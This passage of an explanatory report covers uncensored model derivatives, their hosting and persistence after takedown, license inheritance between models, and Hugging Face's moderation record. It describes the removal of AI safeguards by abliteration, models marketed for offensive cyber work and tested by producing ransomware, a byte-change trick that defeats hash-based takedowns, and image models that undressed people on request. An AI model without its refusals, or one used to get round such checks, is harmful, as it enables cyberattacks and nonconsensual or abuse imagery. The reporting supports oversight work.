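Hobbyists make most of the uncensored models on the hub, but companies sell access to them too. Venice.ai offers 144 models, including Claude and Gemini, and sells an uncensored model for as little as $0.20 per million input tokens. 10a Labs reports that Venice paid the creator of Dolphin to make an uncensored derivative of Mistral-Small-24B. Publishers of uncensored models do run a kind of safety test, but they advertise a low refusal rate. Venice says the Mistral derivative refuses 2.2% of requests.

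Volunteers made 73 compressed copies of the Dolphin derivative, and 77 projects on GitHub use either the model or Venice's service. At least one of these projects is a clone of WormGPT, a chatbot made for criminals. Venice could cut that project off if it relies on the company's service, but not if it runs one of the 73 copies.

Abliteration, founded in Palo Alto in 2025, chose to host its models. At the end of August 2026, it launched a version of GLM-5.3 with many of the safeguards removed, within about a month of the original's release. A spokesperson told Wright that the company's models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm and can't produce images or video. Customers can add their own rules for when the service allows, refuses, rewrites or redacts a request, or passes it to a person.

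Because Abliteration hosts the model, customers can't remove the company's own limits. But the company advertises that by default it keeps no record of prompts or answers. This suits a security firm that has to protect its clients' secrets. It also means that Abliteration can't check past prompts to find out who was planning an attack.

In October the company added a cheaper model, derived from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for "product owners and defenders". That week, researchers had disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly seven in ten websites. Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘*, notes that the model might not interest only defenders. A website's owner and an intruder would both want to know whether the site still had the flaws, and either could use the model to find out.

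Closing one such company would not end the market. AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* offers uncensored versions of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from several providers through a single connection, and automatically switches providers when one is unavailable.

### Why deleting the original seldom removes the model

Suppose a hobbyist uploads an uncensored model and regrets it two weeks later. By then some people have saved the file. One of them has asked a redistributor for a version that fits on a laptop, and the redistributor's software has converted the model into several sizes and uploaded them under another account. Someone else has put a copy in Ollama's library, which is separate from Hugging Face. A few programmers have written applications that fetch that copy by name.

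If the hobbyist then deletes the original page, the redistributor's copies stay up, the applications keep working, and the saved files remain. The hobbyist has no control over those accounts or computers. Anyone who still has the file can also upload it again, as happened with WizardLM-2.

10a Labs counted an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each original, but the copies are very unevenly spread. The 192 originals from one producer, huihui-ai, had about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each. The average for everyone else was just under two, and many models may have had none. A hobbyist might still withdraw a model fairly successfully if nobody redistributed it and few people downloaded it, but popular models, which matter most, persist.

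Removing a redistributor takes down copies that removing a producer would leave up. Triangle104, the account behind 936 of the copies, disappeared from Hugging Face with all its models after 10a Labs had finished collecting data. 10a Labs reports that downstream copies of those models persist but does not count them, so the removal may only have made some of the models harder to find. Hugging Face could in principle delete every copy in the study, because it hosted them all, but it could not delete copies elsewhere. Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the uncensored models they identified had spread from Hugging Face to five other platforms.

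A model can remain available after a takedown, even if it contains malware. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a researcher scanned all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face in November 2026 and found five with malicious content. Two of them, labelled "uncensored", hid a program that lets an intruder control a Windows computer. People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them, and one copy was still available on Ollama a day after the researcher published the findings. Nobody defends malware, but people disagree about whether to remove uncensored models at all. In October 2026, Hugging Face took down an uncensored version of GLM-5.3 marketed for cyberattacks, while another uncensored version by the same publisher stayed up.

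Even if every copy of an uncensored model were deleted, somebody could make another from the base model, and automated tools have made this the easiest part of the process. Hubs can therefore make uncensored models less convenient to get, which may keep them from many casual users, but they can't make them unavailable while the base model is in circulation. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* concludes that safeguards can probably be removed from all open-weight models, and that releasing one may be "catastrophically irreversible". It proposes that developers test how well a model's safeguards resist removal before they publish the weights. Once the developer of a very capable model has uploaded it, nobody can reliably prevent an uncensored version.

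## Do the base model's license terms carry over to the derivative?

The founders can set license terms only for the parts of the hotel model they added. The base developer's terms still cover the rest, so the founders can't give a hotel more rights over the base model than they received. If the base developer forbids commercial use, tagging the derivative "MIT" doesn't lift the ban.

Fine-tuning makes that division hard to draw because it can slightly change nearly all of the 8 billion weights. Many people who modify models choose a looser license tag than their base model's. It is also uncertain whether some of the original terms bind anyone.

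### What a modifier has to do

| License of the base model | Duties when publishing a derivative | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | include the license text and copyright notice | none |
| Apache 2.0 | the same, plus keep attribution notices and mark changed files | none |
| Moonshot's modified MIT | the same as MIT | very large products must credit the model |
| Llama licenses | give attribution | a use policy within the license |
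| Gemma terms | give every recipient a copy of the agreement | a list that includes sexual chatbots |
| Responsible-AI licenses | pass on the use limits | a list of harmful uses, such as surveillance |
| Creative Commons non-commercial | credit the source | no commercial use |

A team that starts from an Apache-licensed model can meet the license terms in a few minutes. It has to include the license text, keep the base developer's notices and state that it has changed the weights. The team can also set different terms for its own version, such as forbidding its use for surveillance, but anyone could still use the base model without that restriction.

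A team that sells software to hotels couldn't build its product on a non-commercial base model. Even if it gave the derivative away, the hotels would be using it commercially. Under the Gemma terms that Laufer and colleagues quoted in 2025, the team could sell the product but would have to give each hotel a copy of Google's agreement. The terms' ban on sexual chatbots wouldn't affect the team, though it would rule out some of the role-play models that hobbyists make.

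Licenses can differ between versions of the same model. Hugging Face tags the licenses of Llama 2, 3, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 separately, so a team needs the license that came with the exact version it downloaded. A derivative can also carry two sets of terms. Chae and colleagues cite DeepSeek's distilled models, which are subject to both the MIT license and the licenses of the models DeepSeek built them from.

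Merging models can combine licenses whose terms conflict. The GPL, a copyleft license, lets people share modified versions only under the same terms, with no extra restrictions. A responsible-AI license requires anyone who shares a modified version to pass on its restrictions. Someone who merges a GPL model with a model under a responsible-AI license can't publish the result without breaking one of the licenses, unless the owner of one of the models grants an exception.

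The MIT and Apache licenses also disclaim liability. MIT's text offers the work "as is", without any warranty, so the founders can't expect the base developer to pay if the model is faulty. The founders can use similar wording in their terms for customers, but it may not protect them from a claim by a hotel guest who acts on dangerous advice, because the guest hasn't accepted either license.

### Notices that publishers leave out

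Permissive licenses such as MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD impose the lightest duties, but most publishers neglect even these. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues searched the license, notice and readme files of 4,077 models labelled with one of these licenses and found no full license text for 95.8% of them. Only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the GitHub applications in the same study.

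Habit probably explains much of the gap. Software developers have long put a license file in each project, but model publishers on Hugging Face can declare a license with one line at the top of the model card. Jewitt and colleagues warn that if the license text and notices are missing, the license may not cover reuse, and ordinary copyright may then leave users without permission.

This risk seems small for the founders. They can't preserve a notice that the base developer never wrote, and a developer that labelled its model as Apache-licensed would have a weak case against someone who relied on that label. The founders should still add the standard text and name the base model, so that hotels can see where the permission came from.

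### Two limits on three Kurdish voices

A set of speech models for Central Kurdish, a language with about 8 million speakers, shows that license terms can carry over to a derivative even when the record of where they came from is lost. The team published three synthetic voices and 35 hours of recorded speech, all labelled CC BY-NC-ND 4.0, a Creative Commons license that forbids commercial use and the sharing of modified versions.

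*Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (Asadpour, 2026) traces each limit on the team's fine-tuned voices to its source. The team fine-tuned F5-TTS, a speech model whose code is under the MIT license but whose pretrained weights are for non-commercial use only. Someone who checked only the code's license would have concluded that selling the voices was allowed. The ban on sharing modified versions came from the writers and narrators of the audiobooks in the training data, who gave permission on that condition.

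The label therefore reflects both limits, but the model card doesn't explain either. It describes the voices as "based on the F5-TTS architecture", which suggests the team borrowed a design and trained its own weights. The team's research paper names the starting weights and explains the audiobook permission, but people who find the models on Hugging Face may not read it.

A company that wants to sell a screen reader using the voices would need permission from both the owners of the F5-TTS weights and the audiobook rights holders. A linguist who wants to adapt a voice to another Kurdish dialect and share it for free mainly needs the rights holders to relax their condition. Asadpour suggests asking them to allow modified models while keeping the recordings under the current terms.

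The license also leaves outsiders unsure whether they may publish a corrected version of the release, even when the repair is small. For example, the release mishandles numbers of nine or more digits, a bug that would take about two lines of code to fix. A web demo of the voices describes its copies of the models as unmodified, although it converts the weights to half precision. It is unclear whether that conversion creates a modified version, and anyone who redistributes a quantised copy of a no-derivatives model faces the same question.

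### How often the terms disappear between models

Laufer and colleagues compared the licenses of 320,065 pairs of parent and child models on Hugging Face. The licenses differed in 15% of pairs, or about 48,000. Some changes were harmless, such as from MIT to Apache, but most ran in one direction. The researchers ranked the 20 most common licenses in the order that best fitted the changes, starting with the Gemma and Llama licenses and ending mostly with copyleft and open Creative Commons licenses. About 84% of changes followed this order, compared with about half expected if changes were random.

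Modifiers who replaced Gemma's license most often chose Apache or MIT, neither of which includes Google's use limits. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal action. Carelessness could also explain the pattern, because a modifier who has always used MIT for software may choose it without reading the base model's license.

In a second study, *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) followed declared licenses along 60,965 lines of descent between language models. They found 250 different license sequences, such as Llama 3 followed by Apache, and classed 87 of them (34.8%) as containing an incompatible step. That percentage is a share of the distinct sequences, not of the lines of descent. The most common problem was a non-commercial license followed by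 one that allows commercial use.

A sequence that occurs once counts as much in the 34.8% as one that occurs thousands of times, so the figure doesn't mean that a third of derivatives have a license conflict. In the same data, at least 92% of the lines of descent kept a single license throughout, so at most 8% could contain a conflict. The change from a Creative Commons non-commercial license to Apache accounted for only 0.31%.

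These figures cover only declared licenses, and more than half of the language models in the study declared none. When Ajibode and colleagues used a program to predict the missing licenses, the share of incompatible sequences rose to 36.8%. The program was correct about 74% of the time in tests, so its predictions are a poor basis for accusing anyone of a breach.

### How often they disappear in applications

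Two other studies looked at software that uses models. Their results are often more dramatic, but they say less about derivatives.

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) started with 9,112 popular models and searched GitHub for Python programs that loaded them. They grouped Llama, Gemma and responsible-AI licenses together as machine-learning licenses. When a model had one of these licenses, the program that loaded it had one only 0.4% of the time, compared with 91.9% for permissive licenses.

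Application developers seem to choose a license without looking at the model's. Across all the applications in the study, 90.6% of licenses were permissive and 0.2% were machine-learning licenses, close to the survival rates for those two types. A permissive license would therefore appear to survive about nine times in ten even if no developer had read it. The 0.4% survival rate for machine-learning licenses probably reflects the same habit, with few developers deliberately removing terms.

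Many of these applications also include an instruction to download a model from Hugging Face rather than the weights themselves. The application developer's MIT license covers the program, but whoever runs it still gets the weights under the base developer's terms. Whether the application developer has broken any duty depends on what the model's license requires of software built around it.

A program that Jewitt and colleagues wrote to check for license conflicts flagged 35.5% of the links between models and applications, mostly because an application under a permissive license used a model with a machine-learning license. A compatibility table from the European Commission flagged only 3.2%, but it doesn't cover the special limits in AI licenses and so misses real duties. A table from an earlier academic study flagged 1.1%. The count depends heavily on the rules a researcher chooses.

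The group's July 2026 study, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues), also included training data. It traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model to an application. In 62.3% of them, at least one of the three had no declared license or only a vague one. Without a license, the owner of a copyrighted work keeps all rights by default.

A few datasets appear in many chains, so the 62.3% doesn't describe the typical dataset or model. ImageNet-1K, a labelled image collection with no declared license, reaches 1,709 applications through 243 models. One popular Apache-licensed model for comparing sentences lists 21 training datasets, nine with no declared license and three under terms that require derivatives to keep the same license. The model's page states the model's license but doesn't establish what rights its makers had in the data.

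In this study, applications kept the machine-learning license of the model they used 4.2% of the time, about ten times as often as in the 2025 study. The difference may come from the sample, since the newer study includes only models that declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face. Both studies found that an application's license rarely includes these terms, but neither rate is a reliable estimate for models in general.

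### A changed label and a breach

If a derivative of a Gemma model carries an Apache tag, the modifier may have breached Google's terms by leaving out Google's agreement and telling users that they could do anything with the model. But the modifier may have included the agreement in the files and chosen the wrong tag. Google may also have given permission privately, or released that version of Gemma under different terms.

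If the modifier published only an adapter, the license tag might refer to that file alone, and whether an adapter legally counts as a derivative of the base model is unsettled. A lawyer would need to see the files, the exact license and any private agreement before calling a mismatch with the base model's license a breach. The large studies mostly compare license tags, because nobody can check all of that for hundreds of thousands of models.

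Lost dataset license terms are even harder to judge. In the United States, a developer may argue that training on copyrighted material is fair use, which needs no permission, and courts have reached different conclusions in such cases. Copying a base model's weights, changing some of them and publishing the result is a more direct form of reuse, so the base model's license is a bigger concern for a modifier than a license that went missing five datasets earlier.

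### Do use policies bind anyone?

Chae and colleagues found use policies cited for only 106 (21.2%) of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. For 89 of these, the policy was part of a custom license, and the other 17 were Gemma models with a separate policy. By comparison, 61.4% of the 500 had permissive licenses.

The researchers left out Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen because neither the model cards nor the licenses mention it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so including them would have nearly doubled the share. But the people a policy is meant for are unlikely to see it if the developer publishes it elsewhere and never links it to the model.

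There are three legal reasons to doubt that such policies bind people who modify a model. The first is that copyright may not cover a model's weights, because it normally protects works with a human author, and a training program calculates the weights. No court has settled the matter, but Chae and colleagues think weights are less likely than source code to qualify. If weights don't qualify, a developer can't use copyright to control what strangers do with them.

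This would also weaken the warning about missing notices, because nobody needs a copyright license to reuse something that copyright doesn't protect. Separate rights can cover code, documentation and training data, so the founders couldn't assume that everything in a download was free to use.

The second doubt is whether people have consented to the policy. A developer can try to enforce a policy as a contract, but a contract binds only people who agreed to it, or who had enough notice for a court to treat them as having agreed. US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website only links to. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), an appeals court refused to hold a customer to terms that he had not been clearly told about.

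Suppose the founders accept Google's terms before downloading a model, then publish a derivative without those terms. The hotels that use it haven't agreed to anything with Google. This is why licenses with use limits require anyone who modifies the model to pass the terms on. If one modifier forgets, everyone who later uses or modifies that version may never agree to them. The same may happen if a redistributor posts a copy that people can download without accepting the terms.

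Finally, a use policy can contradict the license it accompanies. Section 2 of Apache 2.0 gives everyone a broad right to use and modify the work, and the conditions in section 4 for passing it on don't include a ban on particular uses. A modifier who takes a Qwen model under Apache therefore has a good case that Alibaba's separate policy doesn't limit what the license allows. Chae and colleagues also rely on section 9, which they read as making acceptance unnecessary, but that section is about offering warranties, and their argument works without it.

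Gemma's policy has a firmer basis for versions under the terms that Laufer and colleagues quoted, because those terms limit use and require anyone who modifies the model to pass the agreement on. Llama's policy is also part of its license. In both cases, there is no permissive license for the policy to conflict with, but the doubts about copyright and consent remain.

Some critics also question whether developers should be able to impose these limits. Each company decides alone what to forbid, so one may ban a use that another allows. A ban on sexual content covers legal fiction for adults as well as abuse. Critics have more reason to accept a ban on using the model for weapons, because few people would defend that use.

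### What developers can still enforce

If the founders click to accept an agreement before downloading the weights, the base developer can argue that violating its terms is a breach of contract, even if copyright doesn't protect the weights. The developer would still have to discover the breach, find the founders and decide that suing a two-person company was worth the cost.

Courts have enforced open licenses for ordinary software. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that breaking the conditions of such a license could infringe copyright. Jewitt and colleagues cite a 2023 ruling in Milan that a company had lost its BSD license by breaking the terms, and that its commercial distribution was therefore infringement. Both cases concerned code written by people, so they are stronger precedents for the software around a model than for the weights.

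Copyright holders have also taken action over training data. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under an MIT license label until a Danish rights group forced its withdrawal in 2023. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books, and a US court approved the settlement in July 2026. The court had ruled that training on the books was fair use, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. These disputes were about training data rather than a model's license, but Books3 shows that a permissive label offers little protection when the person who applied it had no right to license the work.

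Chae and colleagues reply to the legal doubts by pointing to other forms of pressure. A hub can remove or restrict a model without proving a breach in court, and users can report violations. Terms can also influence careful people without any threat. Young, for instance, held back five derivatives of Gemma-2-27B when publishing the others. A hotel chain's lawyers might reject the founders' product because its license is unclear, and that could matter more to a startup than the risk of a lawsuit.

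### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

Failing to credit a base model can lead to a dispute, as it did when Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, launched Composer 2 as its own advanced model in March 2026. The announcement didn't mention that Cursor had built it from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat, a developer found out within hours by intercepting the tool's requests, which contained the model's identifier.

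Moonshot uses a modified MIT license. The version for the earlier Kimi K2, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Modified MIT License*, has the usual broad permission, notice requirement and disclaimer, but also requires very large commercial products to display the model's name. For K2.5, Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) gives the thresholds for this requirement as 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

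Cursor was probably well above the second threshold. The newsletter Natural 20 put Cursor's revenue at a reported $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month. Even if that estimate were several times too high, the attribution clause would still apply.

The ordinary MIT notice might not have revealed the base model. The MIT license requires a notice in copies of the software, but Cursor's customers use Composer 2 over the internet and don't receive its weights. Moonshot's display clause covers such use because it depends on the size of the product that uses the model.

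After users asked about the references to Kimi, Cursor confirmed the connection. Its vice-president of developer education, Lee Robinson, said that only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model came from the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). That supports Cursor's claim to have done substantial work of its own, but it doesn't affect the attribution duty, because the thresholds depend on users and revenue, not on how much training the modifier adds.

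Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) is much more open. It names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and says the team chose it after testing its knowledge of code and considering how efficiently it would run. Cursor then trained it further on a large dataset, mostly code, before using reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Composer 2.5, which Cursor released in May, uses the same base.

The launch announcement was misleading by omission, but that alone doesn't prove a breach. The attribution clause concerns what customers see in the product, and Moonshot could have privately agreed to different terms with Cursor. Automated checks might also miss the clause. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* lists the Kimi K2 license as "Permissive", the same category as ordinary MIT, so a program that checked only the category would not flag the clause.

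## What do model hubs require of publishers, and what do they remove?

Hugging Face would let the founders upload the hotel model in a few minutes. They would have to accept rules about banned content and promise that they had reduced two risks, but they wouldn't have to show a test result, fill in a model card or wait for approval. Hugging Face can remove a model whenever it likes. In several known cases it acted only after outsiders complained, and it left similar models in place.

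### What Hugging Face bans

Hugging Face has one content policy for models, datasets and demo apps. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, reproduces much of the policy's list of restricted content in *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. The list includes sexual content involving minors, sexual content made without explicit consent, harassment, hate speech, terrorist content, and material that infringes copyright or reveals someone's private details without permission. If the hotel model repeats a guest's email address from its training conversations, the founders may have broken the hub's rules.

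A list like this suits posts and pictures better than models. A model can write a phishing email without containing one, and almost any capable language model can do so if asked the right way. For cyberattacks, the policy partly avoids this problem by basing its restriction on purpose. The clause in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* restricts content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices". A general programming model isn't designed for that, even if it can write an exploit. Nor is a model for testing the systems of clients who have agreed to it, because the access is authorised.

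The same clause also restricts content that attempts to "transmit or generate malicious code". This restriction is harder to apply because a security tester may need a model to do that. Read literally, it could cover most models that are good at security work, but Hugging Face clearly doesn't apply it that way.

None of the listed categories covers removing refusals by itself, so an uncensored model for writing crime fiction may be within the rules, though the same weights would break them if advertised for ransomware. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 the hub hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards.

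According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face also reserves the right to moderate content outside the list as machine learning develops, with "consent as a core value". This lets the company respond to abuses it didn't foresee, but publishers can't tell from this provision what it will object to next.

### A duty that began in Australia

Before uploading, publishers must "take appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that their content could be used to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material, in the wording ConductAtlas archived in August 2026. Pro-terror material is, roughly, content that encourages terrorist acts or explains how to commit them.

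The wording closely follows eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024), which Australia's online safety regulator wrote and which took effect in December 2024. It covers "model distribution platforms", meaning services that make models available and let users upload them. A foreign platform has to comply as far as it serves people in Australia. Under the standard, the platform must:

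- write the upload duty into its terms, along with rights to suspend users and remove models
- enforce that duty appropriately when it learns of a breach, and be ready to prove what it did
- act when it learns that someone has used a hosted model to make either kind of material
- run systems that deter and disrupt such use.

Whether a step is appropriate depends partly on the level of risk and the service's scale and reach. The standard requires regular testing by services that generate high-impact material for users, such as explicit images. A hub that lets people run hosted models in a browser doesn't count as one of these services, and the standard doesn't require hubs to test the models they host.

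eSafety had warned Hugging Face that Australians were downloading models from such hubs and using them to make abuse material, some of it depicting real children. In November 2025 the regulator announced that the company had changed its terms. If Hugging Face learns of a breach and fails to act, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

eSafety describes the duty as covering all account holders, and the clause has no geographical limit, so the founders should assume it applies to them. ConductAtlas, however, labels it as a duty for Australian users. It is less clear when the duty began, because the archived policy is dated April 2025, seven months before eSafety's announcement. Hugging Face may have added the clause later without changing the date.

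Nobody has spelled out what counts as "appropriate steps" for a two-person startup. The Australian rules cover text as well as images, so language models aren't exempt. The founders could reasonably start from the instruction-trained version, check that their data contains nothing of either kind, and confirm that the finished model still refuses such requests. The test plan above already covers most of this.

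The duty is much harder to meet for someone who publishes an uncensored model, because removing every refusal also removes the model's main protection against these two uses. On a strict reading, the publisher would have to keep or restore refusals on those subjects, as Abliteration says it does for child sexual abuse on its hosted service. Hugging Face doesn't appear to enforce the duty that strictly, since thousands of uncensored models are still on the hub.

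### What publishers can leave out

Neither the upload duty nor the banned categories mention a safety test. The hub doesn't require a complete model card either, as the earlier counts of missing risk sections show. The founders could publish without filling in the base-model tag.

The company makes publishers take responsibility instead of asking them for evidence. Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) makes users "solely responsible" for what they post and requires them to have the right to post it. If someone sues Hugging Face over the hotel model, the founders may have to cover its costs, unless the claim arises directly from the company's gross negligence or deliberate misconduct. The terms also cap what either side owes at the fees paid over the past year, or $50 for a free service, with some exceptions.

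These terms also forbid misleading content, so a card that calls an untested model "safe for all guests" could break the rules. Because a blank card would not, a nervous publisher has a small reason to write less. But an honest sentence such as "we have not tested this model for harmful answers" avoids the problem just as well.

The security company Protect AI scans uploads to Hugging Face for malicious code, and users can see the results before they download, according to eSafety's guide for the public, *Hugging Face*. The scan looks for files that could damage a computer, so a model that explains how to make a bomb can still pass. The scan also misses some malicious files, such as those in the five models that hid malware.

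### From a warning to a closed account

Hugging Face has several options short of removal, and it described most of them in its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* (2023). ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content* (2026) confirms that lower ranking is still one of them.

| Step | Who takes it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Not For All Audiences" tag | the publisher | visitors click through a warning |
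| Lower ranking | Hugging Face | fewer people come across the model |
| Gating | the publisher, if Hugging Face asks | users accept terms or wait for approval |
| Making the model private | the publisher, if Hugging Face asks | only the owner or team can open it |
| Disabling or removing it | Hugging Face | nobody can download it from that page |
| Suspending or closing the account | Hugging Face | the publisher loses access |

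The first four steps mainly change who finds the model and how easily. Even removal affects only the hub's own files, and copies remain elsewhere. The 2022 terms also give other users a permanent license to content in a public repository, so they are still allowed to use a model after its publisher deletes it.

The process usually begins with a report from a user. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a model opens a public discussion on its page, where the publisher can respond. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) says the company prefers users and publishers to resolve conflicts together, "intervening only when necessary". This works well if a guest reports that the hotel model invents check-out times, because the founders and everyone else who might use the model can see the complaint.

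Public reporting works badly for a woman who finds an adapter that generates images of her. The person who made the adapter learns from the report that she has found it, and the report may send more people to the page. She can also email the company's safety team, but only if she knows the address. Publishers who think the company has treated them unfairly can complain to it directly or, according to ConductAtlas, go to a certified out-of-court dispute body.

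### How GitHub and Civitai differ

GitHub mainly hosts code, including much of the software for making and running derivatives. It bans projects that encourage or "suggest in any way" the use of AI tools to make child abuse material, terrorist content or sexual images of people without their consent. It judges a project in context, including how its makers configure and market it. GitHub is more explicit about security than Hugging Face. It allows exploits and malware for research because it considers their publication a net benefit to defenders, and it restricts them only in rare cases of very widespread abuse.

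eSafety wanted GitHub to adopt the same upload duty as Hugging Face. eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026) contains the correspondence, in which the regulator pointed to copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model that researchers had linked to abuse material. GitHub replied in May 2025 that it wasn't a model distribution platform, since it blocks files over 100 MiB and its separate feature for large files stops at between 2 and 5 GiB. The regulator answered that a service can be "ill-suited" to distributing models and still allow it.

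eSafety has the better argument about the wording of the standard. A publisher would have to upload the hotel model's 16-gigabyte file in pieces, but a small adapter could fit under even the lower limit. GitHub also objected that it can't detect misuse of a model it doesn't run, which is a real difficulty for any hub.

Civitai adopted a stricter rule in May 2025, when it banned models made to reproduce the likeness of real people, whatever the models' purpose. Moderators only need to establish whom a model depicts, without guessing what its users will do. But the ban also covers satire and people who have consented, such as the woman in the advertising campaign. Hugging Face had no equivalent rule that July, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Its ban on sexual content made without consent applies to what such a model might produce,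 so a model that can also draw the person fully clothed is harder to classify.

### Removals from 2022 to 2026

GPT-4chan was an early test of what Hugging Face would tolerate. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, fine-tuned an open model on years of posts from a 4chan board notorious for racist abuse. He published the model and used it to run bots that posted thousands of messages on the same board. Many researchers objected. Hugging Face first switched off the tool for trying the model in a browser but left the files up, then disabled access completely, even though Kilcher's model card described the model's limits and warned about its source.

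The next dispute was over whether Hugging Face removed models consistently. In late 2023 it removed models that imitated the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, singing. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that a co-founder took one down himself, saying that the terms of the underlying voice software forbade political uses and that Hugging Face's own terms forbade impersonation without consent. Both reasons seem to apply equally to models of Joe Biden's voice, which stayed up.

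China had recently blocked Hugging Face, so people wondered whether the company was trying to please Beijing. It may just have received complaints about one president and not the other. When a hub acts case by case, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is favouring one side or has received more complaints about the other.

Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, under pressure from payment processors that didn't want to be associated with pornography made without consent. The site deleted at least 50,000 of these models, mostly of women. It had announced the ban in advance, and users organised on the chat service Discord to save the files. By July they had used batch-transfer software to re-upload more than 5,000 of them, roughly one in ten, to Hugging Face.

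The new pages had names like "Test model" that didn't identify the person depicted. Users found models of a particular person through a separate website that matched the old Civitai listings to the new files. 404 Media found the models the same way, starting from a list that two University of Zurich researchers had compiled.

That list included each file's hash, a short code calculated from the contents. Identical files have identical hashes, even if their names differ, so Hugging Face could compare new uploads with the list and catch exact copies automatically. An uploader could get past this check by changing a single byte, which gives the file a different hash. The check would still catch people who didn't bother to alter their files, and 5,000 files uploaded in batches suggest that convenience mattered to the uploaders.

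A week after that report, the models were still up. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found one made to generate sexual images of a teenage-looking actress, which had been available for almost five months. When journalists sent Hugging Face links to the models they had reviewed, it removed only some of them and didn't ban the most prolific uploaders. A spokesperson said staff were always working to identify content that broke the guidelines, and invited people to report it.

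In June 2026 Transformer, which also published Stokel-Walker's article, similarly reported that the hub hosted tools for making fake nude images of a former Trump cabinet member and other senior US politicians.

In early October, Hugging Face took down a GLM-5.3 derivative with "abliterated for offensive cyber" in its name ("abliterated" means that someone edited the weights to remove refusals). Another version from the same publisher, which made users accept conditions before downloading it, stayed up. The difference in labels might explain why, but it doesn't explain why a third version, from someone else, was still available in November. That version described itself as "built for offensive cybersecurity", and its makers said they had tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one and not the others.

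In these cases, how the publisher described a model and who complained about it seem to have mattered more than what the model could do. Hugging Face removed files more readily than it banned the people who uploaded them, and it rarely explained what was and wasn't allowed. However, these cases all reached the press. If the company quietly removes many other models after private reports, its overall performance could be better than these examples suggest.

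### An audit of the hub's demo apps

The most systematic evidence on moderation concerns Spaces, the apps on Hugging Face that let people try a model in their browser. In July 2026 AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates online platforms, published *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), an audit of apps and image models. The audit doesn't measure how the hub handles fine-tuned language models like the founders'.

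Bouchaud and Semenzin collected up to 100 of the most-liked apps for each of 14 kinds of generative task. They then had a language model look for moderation in the source code of the apps that produced images or video. Only 3% of these apps checked their outputs, and none checked users' inputs. This method could miss filters that run on another company's server, because the app's own code might not show them.

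They then tested nine models that power some of the most prominent image-editing apps. They gave each one an AI-generated picture of a person and a single plain request to undress the person, with no attempt to trick the model. Seven complied. With so small a sample, the true share among similar models could be anywhere from 40% to 97%, but the finding is still serious because the apps are prominent.

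For the last part of the study, the researchers put their own image-editing apps on the hub and logged what people asked for. The apps always returned an error message instead of an image. Over a week, people submitted 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. A language model sorted the requests, and the researchers checked a sample.

The model classed 73% of the requests, or about 790, as sexual. Of those, 83% were for undressing or otherwise sexualising a person in the uploaded picture, which is about six in ten of all requests. Around 50 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a minor. Few requests involved anyone recognisable. Most of the people in the pictures appeared to be ordinary women, although the researchers couldn't tell how many were real.

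Bouchaud and Semenzin treat 73% as a lower bound for such apps because they hadn't advertised theirs for sexual content. The true share could also be lower, because they removed duplicates before counting, and ordinary requests such as "remove background" probably repeat more often than elaborate sexual ones. People who get an error may also reword their request and try again. The team didn't log accounts, to protect users' privacy, so it couldn't tell whether the requests came from 50 persistent people or 700 casual ones. The figure is still concerning, but it describes requests to a few apps in one week, not the hub's users in general.

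The findings also weaken a common defence of hubs, that they can't watch what people do with downloaded weights, because Hugging Face often supplies the computers that run these apps. It could require a filter there or add one itself, as any hosted service can. The French high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator and a police reporting service (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). An EU ban on nudification apps applies from 2 December 2026.

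### What scale excuses

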